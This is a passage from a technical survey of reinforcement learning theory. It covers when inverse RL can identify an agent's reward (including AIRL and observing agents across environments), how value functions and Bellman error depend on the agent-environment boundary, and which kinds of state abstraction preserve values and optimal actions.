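One remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the current state, which rules out most shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a maximum-entropy agent's behaviour determines a state-only reward up to an added constant if and only if, for every non-constant potential, the average over next states depends on the action in at least one state. When this condition holds in a continuing task, the learned reward works in every environment, because an added constant doesn't change the optimal policy under any dynamics or discount.

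With deterministic dynamics, one can check the condition using a graph that has an edge between two states if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the graph is connected. In the running example, A and B are both one step from A, so the condition holds.

Fu and colleagues proposed the same graph condition for dynamics in general, but Cao and colleagues show that it isn't sufficient when transitions are random. If each state offers only one action and that action can lead to any state, the graph is connected, but the agent has no choices, so we can't learn anything about its reward from its behaviour. The graph condition is sufficient if each state also has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states.

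The graph condition fails when day and night alternate whatever the agent does, as in the earlier example. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to every daytime reward and subtracting 10 from every night-time reward does not change behaviour, because the 10 discounted by one step is 9, which cancels the daytime addition. But if the agent could choose to stay where it is always dark, the altered reward would strongly discourage it from doing so.

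An observer can sometimes tell that the state-only assumption is false. In the running example, a state-only reward would make the agent's preference for going over staying in A equal to its preference for staying over going in B. Both would be 0.9 times the difference in value between B and A. For the maximum-entropy agent with β = 1, these preferences are 0.35 and 3.35, so no state-only reward fits. In such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest using the values that come closest to fitting. Here, those values make the reward for staying 1.5 higher than the reward for going in both states, while the true differences are 1 in A and 2 in B.

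### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues built the state-only assumption into an algorithm called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It trains an agent to imitate an expert and learns a reward at the same time, by repeating three steps:

1. Collect transitions from the agent's current policy π.
2. Train a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the agent's. The classifier's estimate that a transition came from the expert is exp(f)/[exp(f) + π(a|s)], where f is a learned function.
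3. Train the agent with f − log π(a|s) as its reward, which amounts to maximizing f plus an entropy bonus.

If training succeeds completely, the agent acts exactly like the expert and the classifier can only guess. Its estimate is then 1/2 everywhere, so f = log π(a|s). When f can be any function of the state and action, the algorithm therefore learns the expert's advantages, which are the kind of reward that failed in the example above. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues gave f a fixed form:

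f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here h is meant to absorb the shaping, and g is the reward kept for use in other environments. If the dynamics are deterministic, the graph is connected and the true reward depends only on the state, then g equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each up to a constant.

The first test used random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, where agents were rewarded only for acting in one particular state. The version that learned a reward depending only on the state recovered the true reward, and agents trained on it acted optimally after the transition probabilities changed. Agents trained on a reward that could depend on the action did only slightly better than chance in the new environment.

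In a simulated maze, the expert had to pass a wall on the left during training, and the agent had to pass it on the right in the test. AIRL with a state-only reward was the only method that consistently reached the goal. The rewards that depended on the action made agents follow the old path, which was now blocked.

In the hardest test, AIRL learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of the robot's legs. Agents trained on the state-only AIRL reward learned to turn and crawl with the hind legs. They scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 for agents trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the expert by another method scored −58.8 because the robot didn't move forward. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method, scored about −44 whether or not its reward was state-only, but it did badly even when the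 environment stayed the same, so its failure is weak evidence about shaping.

Restricting the reward to depend only on state can make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only reward, while the expert scored 1,811.2.

Later work has been less favourable to AIRL. In the maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues described in the previous section, agents trained on rewards from two versions of AIRL did far worse than agents trained on the true reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that the guarantee holds only when the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the transitions cover and connect all the states, and training reaches the exact optimum.

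The dynamics need to be deterministic. If an action can lead to two next states, log π(a|s) is still a single number, but f takes two different values unless h is the same in both states, so the classifier may be unable to represent the right answer. Kang describes a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its average under a learned model of the dynamics. This removes the mismatch, but the reward is still ambiguous if there is a non-constant potential whose average over next states doesn't depend on the action.

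### Watching the same agent in several environments

An observer who can't assume a state-only reward may be able to watch the agent under different dynamics. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) cites an early result by Amin and Singh, who showed that one can recover the reward by changing the dynamics and observing the expert's response. According to Cao and colleagues, however, this result covers state-only rewards and recovers them up to scale and an added constant. The scale is undetermined because the expert makes no mistakes.

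For maximum-entropy agents, Cao and colleagues show that two environments are typically enough, even when the reward depends on the action. The failed "go" itself provides a suitable second environment. Suppose an observer watches the agent from the running example, with β = 1, both before and after "go" in A stops working:

1. After the change, both actions in A lead back to A, so only the immediate rewards can make the agent prefer one. It stays 73% of the time, and log(0.73/0.27) = 1, so the reward for staying in A is 1 higher than for going.
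2. Before the change, the agent preferred going by 0.35, even though the immediate reward was 1 lower. The future must therefore have made up 1.35, which means that B's soft value was 1.35/0.9 = 1.5 higher than A's.
3. In B, the agent preferred staying by 3.35. The difference in future value accounts for 1.35 of this, so the reward for staying in B is 2 higher than for going.
4. The reward for staying in a state equals the logarithm of the probability of staying plus a tenth of the state's soft value. The logarithms are −0.88 in A and −0.03 in B, so the reward for staying in B is 0.85 + 0.15 = 1 higher than for staying in A.

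If the reward for staying in A is x, the other three rewards are x − 1 for leaving A, x + 1 for staying in B and x − 1 for leaving B. These are the true rewards up to a constant.

In general, each of the two environments has its own unknown value function, so there are 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. Each state and action gives one equation, because the reward must be the same in both environments. Rolland and colleagues turn these equations into a rank test. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ contain the action's transition probabilities in the two environments, and then stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The example meets this condition, since it has four unknowns and the rank is 3.

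Observing two agents with different known discounts in the same environment can also be enough to identify the reward. The simplest case is when one agent has a discount of 0, because its choices depend only on immediate rewards and so show how those rewards differ between actions. Rolland and colleagues prove that two discounts identify the reward if and only if the dynamics would let an observer identify a state-only reward from one agent. The running example meets this condition.

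Observing a single agent is sometimes enough to identify the reward if its task ends at a known time. On the last step, the agent acts as if its discount were 0, and on earlier steps it also takes the future into account. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues to show when this identifies the reward, assuming that the reward doesn't change over time and that the observer knows any extra reward given at the end. With deterministic dynamics, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and that the task lasts at least one step longer than the agent needs to reach any other state. In the running example, two steps are enough.

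### Limits of adding environments

Observing an agent in any number of environments cannot fully determine its reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove this for variables that depend only on their own past, and give the weather, customer demand and stock prices as examples. An observer cannot detect a bonus for sunshine, just as they cannot detect a nightly bonus, even by watching the agent in several climates.

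This ambiguity affects predictions of behaviour only if the agent can influence the variable in the new environment. An unknown bonus for sunshine, for example, doesn't affect the agent's behaviour if it still can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts is guaranteed to yield an optimal policy in a third environment. This condition can hold even if the reward isn't identifiable.

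Similar environments may identify the reward in theory but not in practice. If "go" in A failed only 1% of the time in the second environment, the rank would still be 3. But the equation that determines the difference in value between A and B would have a coefficient of 0.009 instead of 0.9, so errors in the estimated policies would affect that difference a hundred times as much. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank is unreliable when the transition probabilities are estimates, because tiny errors can change it. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest, which measures how strongly the equations amplify errors.

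### Restricting the family of rewards

An observer with only one environment can rule out some rewards in advance, commonly by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and fuel use, so that only the weights are unknown. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that one environment is then enough to identify the weights for a maximum-entropy agent, provided that no combination of features amounts to potential shaping on the states and actions the agent can encounter. The squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If some combination does amount to shaping, more demonstrations don't reveal how much of it the reward contains.

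In the running example, suppose the observer knows that going has the same reward in both states, but not what that reward is. Shaping preserves this equality only if 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(B), which requires Φ(A) = Φ(B). The observer can then determine all four rewards from the original environment alone, up to the same constant added to each.

Rolland and colleagues combine feature weights with two environments. Fewer features make identification easier, and the added constant can also be determined if no weighted sum of the features is constant. Kang prefers to fix the reward of one reference action in each state, because this also works with random transitions and rewards that depend on the action.

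These restrictions are reliable only if there are good reasons for them. In the running example, behaviour in the original environment gives two numbers, the preferences in A and in B. If we assume that going has the same reward in both states, the reward function still has two free numbers, apart from the constant, so it can fit any behaviour perfectly. The observer could discover that the assumption was wrong only by seeing the agent in a different environment.

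## How value functions depend on the boundary between agent and environment

The previous sections took the set of states as given. But someone has to decide what counts as a state, and the right choice is less obvious when the agent processes its inputs before acting on them.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) uses Atari video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, as an example. The game produces a high-resolution screen, a program shrinks it, and a neural network estimates Q\* from the small image. An engineer can count the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the states are small images, or as part of the agent, so that the states are full screens. The computer does the same calculations either way, but Q\* generally differs. When the states are full screens, two screens that shrink to the same image can have different values if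 they differ in a detail that affects future rewards. When the states are small images, both screens are the same state and share one value.

Many learning algorithms aren't affected by where the engineer draws the boundary between agent and environment, as long as the network and its inputs stay the same. But the boundary does affect whether many theorems about these algorithms apply, because they assume that the functions the agent can learn include Q\*.

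### Two guarantees for one task

Jiang demonstrates this with a contextual bandit, a task in which the agent sees a context, takes one action, receives a reward and stops. Suppose the context is a screen that is equally likely to be red or blue, and the only action gives a reward of 1 on red and 0 on blue. The agent is colour-blind, so the only value function it can learn gives every screen a value of 0.5.

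If the states include the colour, Q\* is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and the agent can't represent it. If they omit the colour, there is a single state with a random reward, Q\* is 0.5, and the agent represents it perfectly. A standard theorem guarantees that the learned policy has an expected reward of at least

v\* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v\* is the optimal policy's expected reward, and C is large if the data rarely include some action. The term ε measures how much worse the learned function fits than the best available one, and ε_approx is the mean squared distance between Q\* and the closest function the agent can learn.

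In this task, v\* is 0.5, C is 1 and ε is 0. If the states omit the colour, ε_approx is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. If they include it, ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2·0.5 = −0.5, which is uninformative because no reward is negative. The agent earns 0.5 on average in both cases, since it has only one action. Any bound that subtracts something for approximation error falls below 0.5 when the states include the colour, so a sharper proof would not remove the difference between the two guarantees.

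### What depends on the boundary

If the agent can choose its actions, the boundary can also affect which policy is optimal. Suppose the agent has to name the colour and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The table includes the Bellman error, which is the average squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation when one substitutes guessed values.

| Quantity | States include the colour | States omit the colour |
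|---|---|---|
| Q\* for saying "red" | 1 on red, 0 on blue | 0.5 |
| V\* | 1 on both screens | 0.5 |
| Optimal policy | Name the colour on the screen | Any policy |
| Optimal expected reward | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bellman error of the guess 0.5 for always saying "red" | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expected reward of always saying "red" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last row is the same in both columns. Jiang explains that one can estimate the expected return of a fixed policy by running it many times from the starting distribution and averaging the returns, without deciding what the states are. Estimating the value of a particular state requires averaging over the runs that pass through it, so one must decide which situations count as the same state. The optimal expected reward depends on the boundary because more detailed states allow more policies.

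### Why data can't reveal the Bellman error

Many algorithms try to reduce the Bellman error, because with a discount below 1 and finitely many states only the true value function makes it zero in every state. However, Sutton and Barto's textbook proves that a learner may be unable to determine the Bellman error even from unlimited data. The proof compares two processes in which the agent has no choices:

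- **Late flip.** There are two states, X and Y. Leaving X gives a reward of 0 and leads to Y. In Y, a coin flip decides between a reward of −1 and staying in Y, and a reward of 1 and returning to X.
- **Early flip.** The coin flip happens on arrival in Y and determines which of two versions of Y the process enters. Y₁ always gives a reward of 1 and leads to X. Y₂ always gives −1 and leads to another flip between Y₁ and Y₂.

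If the learner can't tell Y₁ from Y₂, it sees the same data in both processes. It sees one X and then a run of Ys, each followed by −1 except the last, which is followed by 1. A run of k Ys has probability 2⁻ᵏ in both processes.

If the learner guesses that every value is 0, the Bellman error under late flip is 0, because the rewards of 1 and −1 average to 0 in Y. Under early flip, the gap is 0 in X, 1 in Y₁ and −1 in Y₂. The process spends a third of its time in each state, so the Bellman error is 2/3. The learner can't find out whether its Bellman error is 0 or 2/3.

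The learner also can't find out which guess minimizes the Bellman error. With γ = 0.9, the minimizer under late flip is 0 for both states. Under early flip, it is about −0.33 for X and 0.17 for Y. The true values under early flip are 0 for X, 1 for Y₁ and −1 for Y₂, so a learner that has to give Y₁ and Y₂ the same number would estimate the values better by choosing 0 for both X and Y.

The value error, which is the average squared distance between a guess and the true values, also depends on the process. For the all-zero guess, it is 0 under late flip and 2/3 under early flip, but that guess minimizes it in both. The learner can measure the average squared distance between its guesses and the returns it observes, which equals the value error plus a variance that doesn't depend on the guess. It can therefore find the best guess by minimizing this distance, without knowing how large the remaining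 value error is.

Jiang considers Sutton and Barto's result obvious given that the Bellman error depends on the boundary. The two processes differ only in whether the state includes the result of the coin flip, which the learner can't determine from its data. Jiang adds that this doesn't invalidate algorithms that minimize the Bellman error, because they don't estimate that error directly. The Bellman error of a single function is ill-defined, but it may be well defined relative to a class of functions that meets certain conditions.

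*A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) develops a version of the Bellman error that a learner can determine from data. Let δ(s) be the gap in state s. The expression 2δ(s)h(s) − h(s)² is largest when h(s) = δ(s), where it equals δ(s)². The Bellman error is therefore the largest average of this expression that any function h can achieve. In Sutton and Barto's example, the learner must give Y₁ and Y₂ the same value, but h can differ between them. The paper argues that h should be restricted in the same way as the values. The gaps of 1 and −1 then average to 0, and the restricted Bellman error of the all-zero guess is 0 in both processes.

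This restricted version is never larger than the ordinary Bellman error, and a different guess may minimize it. It removes the ambiguity by putting the boundary between agent and environment at the learner's inputs, so a learner with different inputs would have a different Bellman error.

Even with a fixed boundary, a small Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate values. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) find that the Bellman error is a poor proxy for accuracy, partly because errors on the two sides of the equation cancel. In the running example, if the guesses are 28 and 30 but the true values are 18 and 20, each guess is too high by 10. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation also rises by 0.9·10 = 9, so the Bellman error is only 1 in each state.

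### Resetting to the same state

A standard method for estimating the Bellman error without bias seems to contradict Sutton and Barto's result. It requires two independent samples of what follows the same state and action, and multiplies the gaps calculated from each. Under late flip, with a guess of 0 everywhere, each gap in Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Squaring a single gap always gives 1, but the product of two independent gaps averages 0, which is the correct Bellman error for Y.

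To get the second sample, one has to return to the same state. Jiang points out that this is usually possible only in a simulator and that the result depends on the method. One can copy the computer's entire memory and restore it later, or replay the same actions until the same observations recur.

Suppose a simulator draws its coin flips from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose internal state determines every future draw. Restoring the simulator's memory also restores the generator, so the flip is the same each time and the product is always 1. If the observations are replayed with new random numbers instead, the product averages 0. Each answer is correct for a different boundary, so the engineer's choice of reset method determines which Bellman error is measured.

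The same choice arises in Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many continuations from the current state before choosing an action. If each simulation starts from a copy of the full memory, the simulations reveal how every future coin flip will turn out.

### Moving all chance into the starting state

Any task with random transitions has an equivalent description in which only the starting state is random. Jiang credits the construction to Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan, who published it in 2000. One writes each random transition as a deterministic function of the state, the action and a random number σ:

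s′ = T(s, a, σ)

One draws all the random numbers for an episode at the beginning and includes them in the starting state, so every later transition is deterministic. Jiang calls this boundary 0.

An agent that could see these states would know all future chance events. Suppose that at every step, an agent can bet on a coin flip, winning 1 on heads and losing 1 on tails, or pass for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, an ordinary agent can't get an expected return above 0. At boundary 0, the optimal agent bets only when the coin will land heads, which gives it an average of 0.5 per step and an expected return of 5. Its value in a particular state ranges from 0, if all future flips are tails, to 10, if all are heads. Always betting has an expected return of 0 in both descriptions.

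The construction gives every environment a deterministic description, but this doesn't make learning algorithms for deterministic environments suitable everywhere. In a deterministic environment, these algorithms are more reliable than the usual ones. One sample is enough to calculate the gap in the Bellman equation, so a learner can minimize the squared gap directly, and the process always converges. Jiang explains that when applied to the deterministic description of a random environment, the algorithms would aim at the Q\* of an agent that foresees every chance event. A real learner doesn't see the random numbers, so it can't come close to representing this function.

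Boundary 0 also shows why an agent's performance has to be an average over starting states. If an experimenter always began the betting game in a state where every future flip is heads, betting would appear to always win.

### Demonstrations from an expert that sees more

A learner may get nothing useful from copying an optimal agent if that agent sees more than the learner. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* proves this with an extension of the colour-naming task in which the agent first chooses between two doors. The screen is red 90% of the time behind the left door and 50% of the time behind the right door. The agent then has to name the colour.

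A colour-blind learner should take the left door and say "red", for an expected reward of 0.9. An expert that can see colours gets a reward of 1 behind either door, so taking the left door, taking the right door and choosing at random are all optimal for the expert. A learner that copies an expert who chooses at random, and then always says "red", earns 0.7 on average. If the expert always takes the right door, the learner averages 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

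Some imitation methods estimate how much reward the expert gets after each action, instead of copying the actions directly. This doesn't help here, because the expert's reward is always 1, although researchers have seen it as a solution for learners that can't represent the expert's policy. The demonstrations may still contain an indirect clue, since an expert that uses both doors says "red" more often behind the left one. A learner that knew the expert could see colours might use this to work out which door is better, but neither kind of imitation does.

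Jiang raises the problem because researchers have trained neural networks to imitate tree search in Atari games. The search usually restores the full memory for convenience, but the network sees only the screen. The search's demonstrations can therefore depend on future random events that the network can't see.

### An analysis that doesn't depend on the boundary

Another reason to avoid assumptions about Q\* is that a learner can't check them against ordinary data. Jiang proves this by comparing two bandits with a very large number of contexts and a single action. In one, a fair coin decides each reward. In the other, each context has a fixed reward of 0 or 1, chosen at random beforehand. An agent that can learn only the constant function 0.5 represents Q\* perfectly in the coin-flip bandit but has a mean squared error of 0.25 in the fixed-reward bandit.

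To tell the bandits apart, the agent has to see the same context twice. With a million contexts and 100 samples, the probability of any repeat is about 0.5%. For any sample size, a large enough number of contexts makes the agent's answer almost no better than a guess.

Jiang therefore replaces the usual assumptions with ones that depend on states and actions only through the numbers that learnable functions assign to them, averaged over data the agent could encounter. These numbers and averages are the same wherever one draws the boundary.

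The analysis covers fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that resembles the methods behind well-known Atari agents. The learner has a fixed set of recorded transitions and a class F of functions it can learn. It works as follows:

1. Choose any function f from F as the initial estimate of Q\*.
2. For each recorded transition, calculate the target r + γ maxₐ′ f(s′,a′).
3. Replace f with the function in F that has the smallest average squared distance from the targets.
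4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for k rounds, then always take the action with the highest estimated value.

The standard analysis assumes that for every f in F, the exact right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation is also in F. It also assumes that the data cover every state and action the learned policies might lead to. Jiang replaces these with two weaker conditions:

- **Coverage.** If two functions in F are close on the recorded data, they are also close on the data that the learned policies would produce. More precisely, the average squared distance is at most C times as large.
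- **Closure on average.** For every f in F, there is a function g in F whose average equals the average target, on all data the learned policies could produce. In addition, the squared error of any other function in F exceeds that of g by exactly the average squared distance between the two.

The requirement about squared error is necessary. Suppose both screens in the one-action bandit give a reward of 0.5, and the agent can learn only two value functions. The first assigns 1 to red and 0 to blue, and the second assigns 0.6 to both. The first has the correct average of 0.5, but its mean squared error is 0.25. The second has an error of only 0.01, so the algorithm selects it even though its average is wrong.

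Let B be the operation that turns each f into its g. Jiang shows that B brings functions closer together, as the Bellman operation does in the uniqueness proof for V\*, but only on average over data and not in every state. Applying B repeatedly therefore leads to a function f\* that B leaves unchanged on all data the policies could produce. This f\* takes the place of Q\*. The learned policy's expected return is at least that of the policy that is greedy for f\*, minus

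[2/(1 − γ)] · [√(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᵏV_max]

where V_max is the largest possible return and ε now bounds the error in each round of fitting.

In the original bandit, the average reward is 0.5 whether or not the states include the colour, so the function 0.5 satisfies the conditions and the guarantee is 0.5 under both descriptions. More generally, the new assumptions hold at every boundary if the standard assumptions hold at any one of them.

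The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, one could run 57 rounds and keep Cε below about 0.000006.

More fundamentally, f\* need not be the correct value of any individual state. In the one-action bandit, 0.5 is wrong for both red and blue. The guarantee also compares the learned policy only with the greedy policy for f\*. In the colour-naming task, it therefore compares a colour-blind learner with an expected reward of 0.5, not with the 1 that a learner with colour vision could earn. The result removes the dependence on the boundary but not on what the agent can represent, because a different class F can have a different f\*.

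The new conditions are also hard to check in full. One can estimate each average from data, but the conditions must hold for every function in F and for all data the policies could produce. Jiang leaves open how the new bounds compare with the standard ones when the conditions hold only approximately. Jiang doesn't recommend abandoning the standard assumptions, which are stronger and make the mathematics easier.

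### Values of whole histories

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines values on histories instead of on chosen states. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. A history is the sequence of past actions and percepts. An MDP is the special case in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action.

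If values are defined on histories, late flip and early flip have the same value function, because any given sequence of observations and rewards is equally likely in both. For example, the expected return after the agent moves from X to Y is 0 in both processes, even if the coin has already landed, because the history doesn't include the result.

When the boundary hides part of the environment's state, one can treat histories as the states of an MDP. But one still has to decide what counts as an observation, so each boundary produces its own set of histories. For example, a history of colour screens leads to different values from a history of the same screens in grey. Jiang argues for this reason that the boundary problem has little to do with hidden information.

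Histories are also impractical as states, so an agent has to summarize them. No history occurs twice in one continuous run, and with two actions and two possible percepts, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, histories of 20 steps.

Dong and colleagues study an agent that compresses its history into a small state, which it updates after each observation. The small state may predict the future less well than the full history. They prove that the agent's long-run loss per step is at most a constant times the distortion, which is the accuracy lost by predicting optimal values from the small state instead of the history. The bound doesn't depend on the environment's complexity. The distortion is zero if all histories with the same small state have the same optimal values, as in the groupings that the next section discusses.

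A simulated service station illustrates the approach. Each customer pays $1 on arrival, fast service costs $0.50 per step, and slow service is free but may take longer. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present, but the arrival rate depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. The same agent state can therefore be worth more or less depending on recent service times. The best policy is simply to provide fast service every time, which earns an average profit of $0.50 per step. In 200 simulations, a version of Q-learning eventually learned that its choices affected future arrivals, and its profit improved. Two simpler agents stayed with slow service. One assumed that the arrival rate would never change, and the other judged fast service by trying it only a small fraction of the time.

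### Where to draw the line

Sutton and Barto suggest counting anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, and so does the calculation of its reward, even if the agent knows exactly how the calculation works. A fixed program that shrinks game screens would also belong to the environment.

The rule is harder to apply inside a neural network. Training changes every layer of a typical network, so every layer would belong to the agent. If an engineer freezes the early layers and trains only the later ones, the early layers become part of the environment, although the network may compute the same outputs as before. Sutton and Barto accept that the boundary can be in different places for different purposes. In a complex robot, for instance, one agent's high-level decisions can be part of the state that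 a lower-level agent faces.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend Jiang's argument from value functions to agency. Their definition requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each requirement depends on a prior choice, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame.

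They cite Jiang on the boundary, along with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which one can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. For the source of action, they rely on work by Kenton and colleagues on finding agents in causal models, where what counts as the source depends on which variables the model includes. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the policy counts. They also note that one could describe even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° as having the goal of setting the room to 20°. A later section discusses what justifies ascribing a goal to a system.

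The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof to future work. Their examples do not fully support their claim that the choices are arbitrary, since an engineer may have good reasons to prefer one boundary, such as wanting to compare a colour-blind learner with the best colour-blind policy. Abel and colleagues themselves consider choosing frames by how well they predict or explain a system's behaviour, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

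Jiang is also more specific, identifying a fixed policy's expected return from the starting distribution as a quantity that stays the same at every boundary. Abel and colleagues don't identify anything comparable for agency.

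## Grouping states without losing values or optimal actions

A designer who shrinks game screens, as in the previous section, treats all screens with the same small image as one state. This is an example of a state abstraction, a function φ that assigns each state s to a group φ(s). If a robot handles ten objects and each can be in one of ten places, there are ten billion arrangements. A planner that treats many of them as one state has far fewer values to calculate. But the values or best actions in the smaller problem may be wrong for the original one.

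Planning with groups requires an MDP whose states are the groups. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) constructs one by giving each state a weight, with the weights within a group adding up to 1. A group's reward for an action is the weighted average of its members' rewards, and its transition probabilities are the weighted averages of its members' probabilities of moving to each group. The agent then takes the group's best action in every state of the group.

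### Five kinds of grouping

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguish five kinds of grouping by what the states in a group must have in common:

1. equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to each group, for every action (a bisimulation)
2. equal Q-values under every policy
3. equal Q\*
4. an optimal action in common, with the same value in each state
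5. an optimal action in common, whatever its value

Each condition implies the next, so the groups can grow from the first kind to the fifth. In the second condition, "every policy" must mean every policy that acts the same way in grouped states. Otherwise, a policy could act well after one state and badly after the other, which would give even bisimilar states different values.

In the running example, the agent should leave A and stay in B, so none of the five conditions allows merging A and B. They all allow merging two versions of A that differ only in the colour of an irrelevant lamp.

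Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarizes what each kind of grouping guarantees for planning and for Q-learning that stores one value for each group and action. The table also shows which values in the smaller MDP are correct in the original.

| Kind | Values that carry back | Is the best plan for the groups optimal in the original? | Q-learning on the groups |
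|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Those of every policy that acts alike in grouped states | Yes | Converges to Q\* |
| 2. All Q-values | The same | Yes | Converges to Q\* |
| 3. Q\* | Q\* | Yes | Converges to Q\* |
| 4. Optimal action and its value | V\* | Yes | May not converge, but its preferred actions are optimal |
| 5. Optimal action | None in general | Not always | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

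Planning works for the first four kinds because all states in a group have the same V\* and share an optimal action. Averaging Q\* over the group gives V\* for that action and at most V\* for any other. V\* therefore satisfies the Bellman optimality equation of the smaller MDP, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. If every state has a positive weight in the average, an action's average equals V\* only if it is optimal in every state of the group, so any optimal policy for the smaller MDP is also optimal in the original.

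Q-learning is less reliable with the fourth kind. Suppose going left is worth 5 in both of two grouped states, while going right is worth 3 in one and 4 in the other. The learner stores a single number for going right, which depends on how often it tries that action in each state. If its behaviour keeps changing, the number may never settle, but in the long run it stays below 5, so the learner still goes left.

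Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a grid in which the state also includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. The agent can change either one anywhere, but doing so only reduces its reward. Changing the counter always reduces it by 1, while the reduction from changing the colour depends on the current colour. The colour therefore affects Q\*, but not the best action or its value. If d is 100, each position on the grid has 10,000 states. Grouping by Q\* reduces these to 100, and the fourth kind reduces them to one. The fifth kind also ignores the vertical position, and planning with it gives a suboptimal policy.

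### Why a shared optimal action isn't enough

A smaller example shows what goes wrong with the fifth kind. At a fork, an agent can go left to a poor field for a reward of 1 or right to a rich field for a reward of 0. In either field, the agent then harvests by machine or by hand, and the task ends. Harvesting by machine earns a reward of 10 in the rich field and 2 in the poor one, and harvesting by hand earns 1 less in either. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0.9·10 = 9 and going left is worth 1 + 0.9·2 = 2.8.

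The machine is the best choice in both fields, so the fifth condition allows merging them. Both paths then lead to the same merged field, and going left looks better by 1 whatever the weights. With equal weights, left appears to be worth 1 + 0.9·6 = 6.4 and right 0.9·6 = 5.4. Q-learning makes the same mistake, and more experience doesn't correct it. Once the learner mostly goes left, its estimate of the merged field's value approaches 2, so left still looks better, at 2.8 against 1.8.

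The merged description can still express the best policy, which is to go right and use the machine, so Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which looks for good policies directly, may still be effective.

Potential shaping with Φ = V\* removes the problem. Using the machine then gives a reward of 0 in both fields, and working by hand gives −1, so the fields are bisimilar. At the fork, going right gives 0 and going left gives 1 + 0.9·2 − 9 = −6.2, so a planner that merges the fields goes right. But shaping the rewards this way requires already knowing V\*.

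Shaping can also prevent states from being merged. In the running example, suppose the potential is 10 when the irrelevant lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark. A is then worth 8 when the lamp is lit and 18 when it is dark, so only the fifth condition still allows merging the two versions of A.

### Equal values for different reasons

States can have equal values without being bisimilar. Suppose state u gives a reward of 5 and ends the task, while state w gives a reward of 0 and leads to state x, which gives a reward of 5/γ and then ends the task. Both u and w have value 5, so we can merge them under the third condition, but they aren't bisimilar because their immediate rewards differ.

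If the agent has no choices, every policy gives both w and u a value of 5, so the second condition also allows the merger. But if the agent can decline the payment in x, a policy that declines it gives w a value of 0 and u a value of 5. The second condition then fails, even though Q\* is still equal for the two states.

With equal weights, the merged state gives a reward of 2.5 and leads to x half the time. Its optimal value is 2.5 + 0.9·0.5·5.56 = 5, which is correct, even though neither u nor w gives a reward of 2.5. (The next section discusses other models that describe the environment incorrectly but produce correct values.) For the policy that declines, the merged state has a value of 2.5, which is wrong for both u and w.

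A new reward can give the two states different values. If x gives a reward of 1 and all other rewards are 0, u has value 0 and w has value 0.9, even though the new reward is the same for u and w. This couldn't happen if they were bisimilar. The bisimulation condition on transition probabilities doesn't involve rewards, so a bisimulation remains valid for any new reward that is equal within each group for every action. A new discount also gives u and w different values. If γ falls to 0.8 and x still gives a reward of 5.56, the value of w is only 4.44.

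### Relabelling actions

Bisimulation compares actions with the same name, so it can miss a symmetry. Suppose an agent moves left or right along a row of five cells, and stepping off either end gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9, the cells have optimal values 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first and last cells are mirror images, but they aren't bisimilar, because going left gives a reward of 1 in the first cell and 0 in the last. No two of the five cells are bisimilar.

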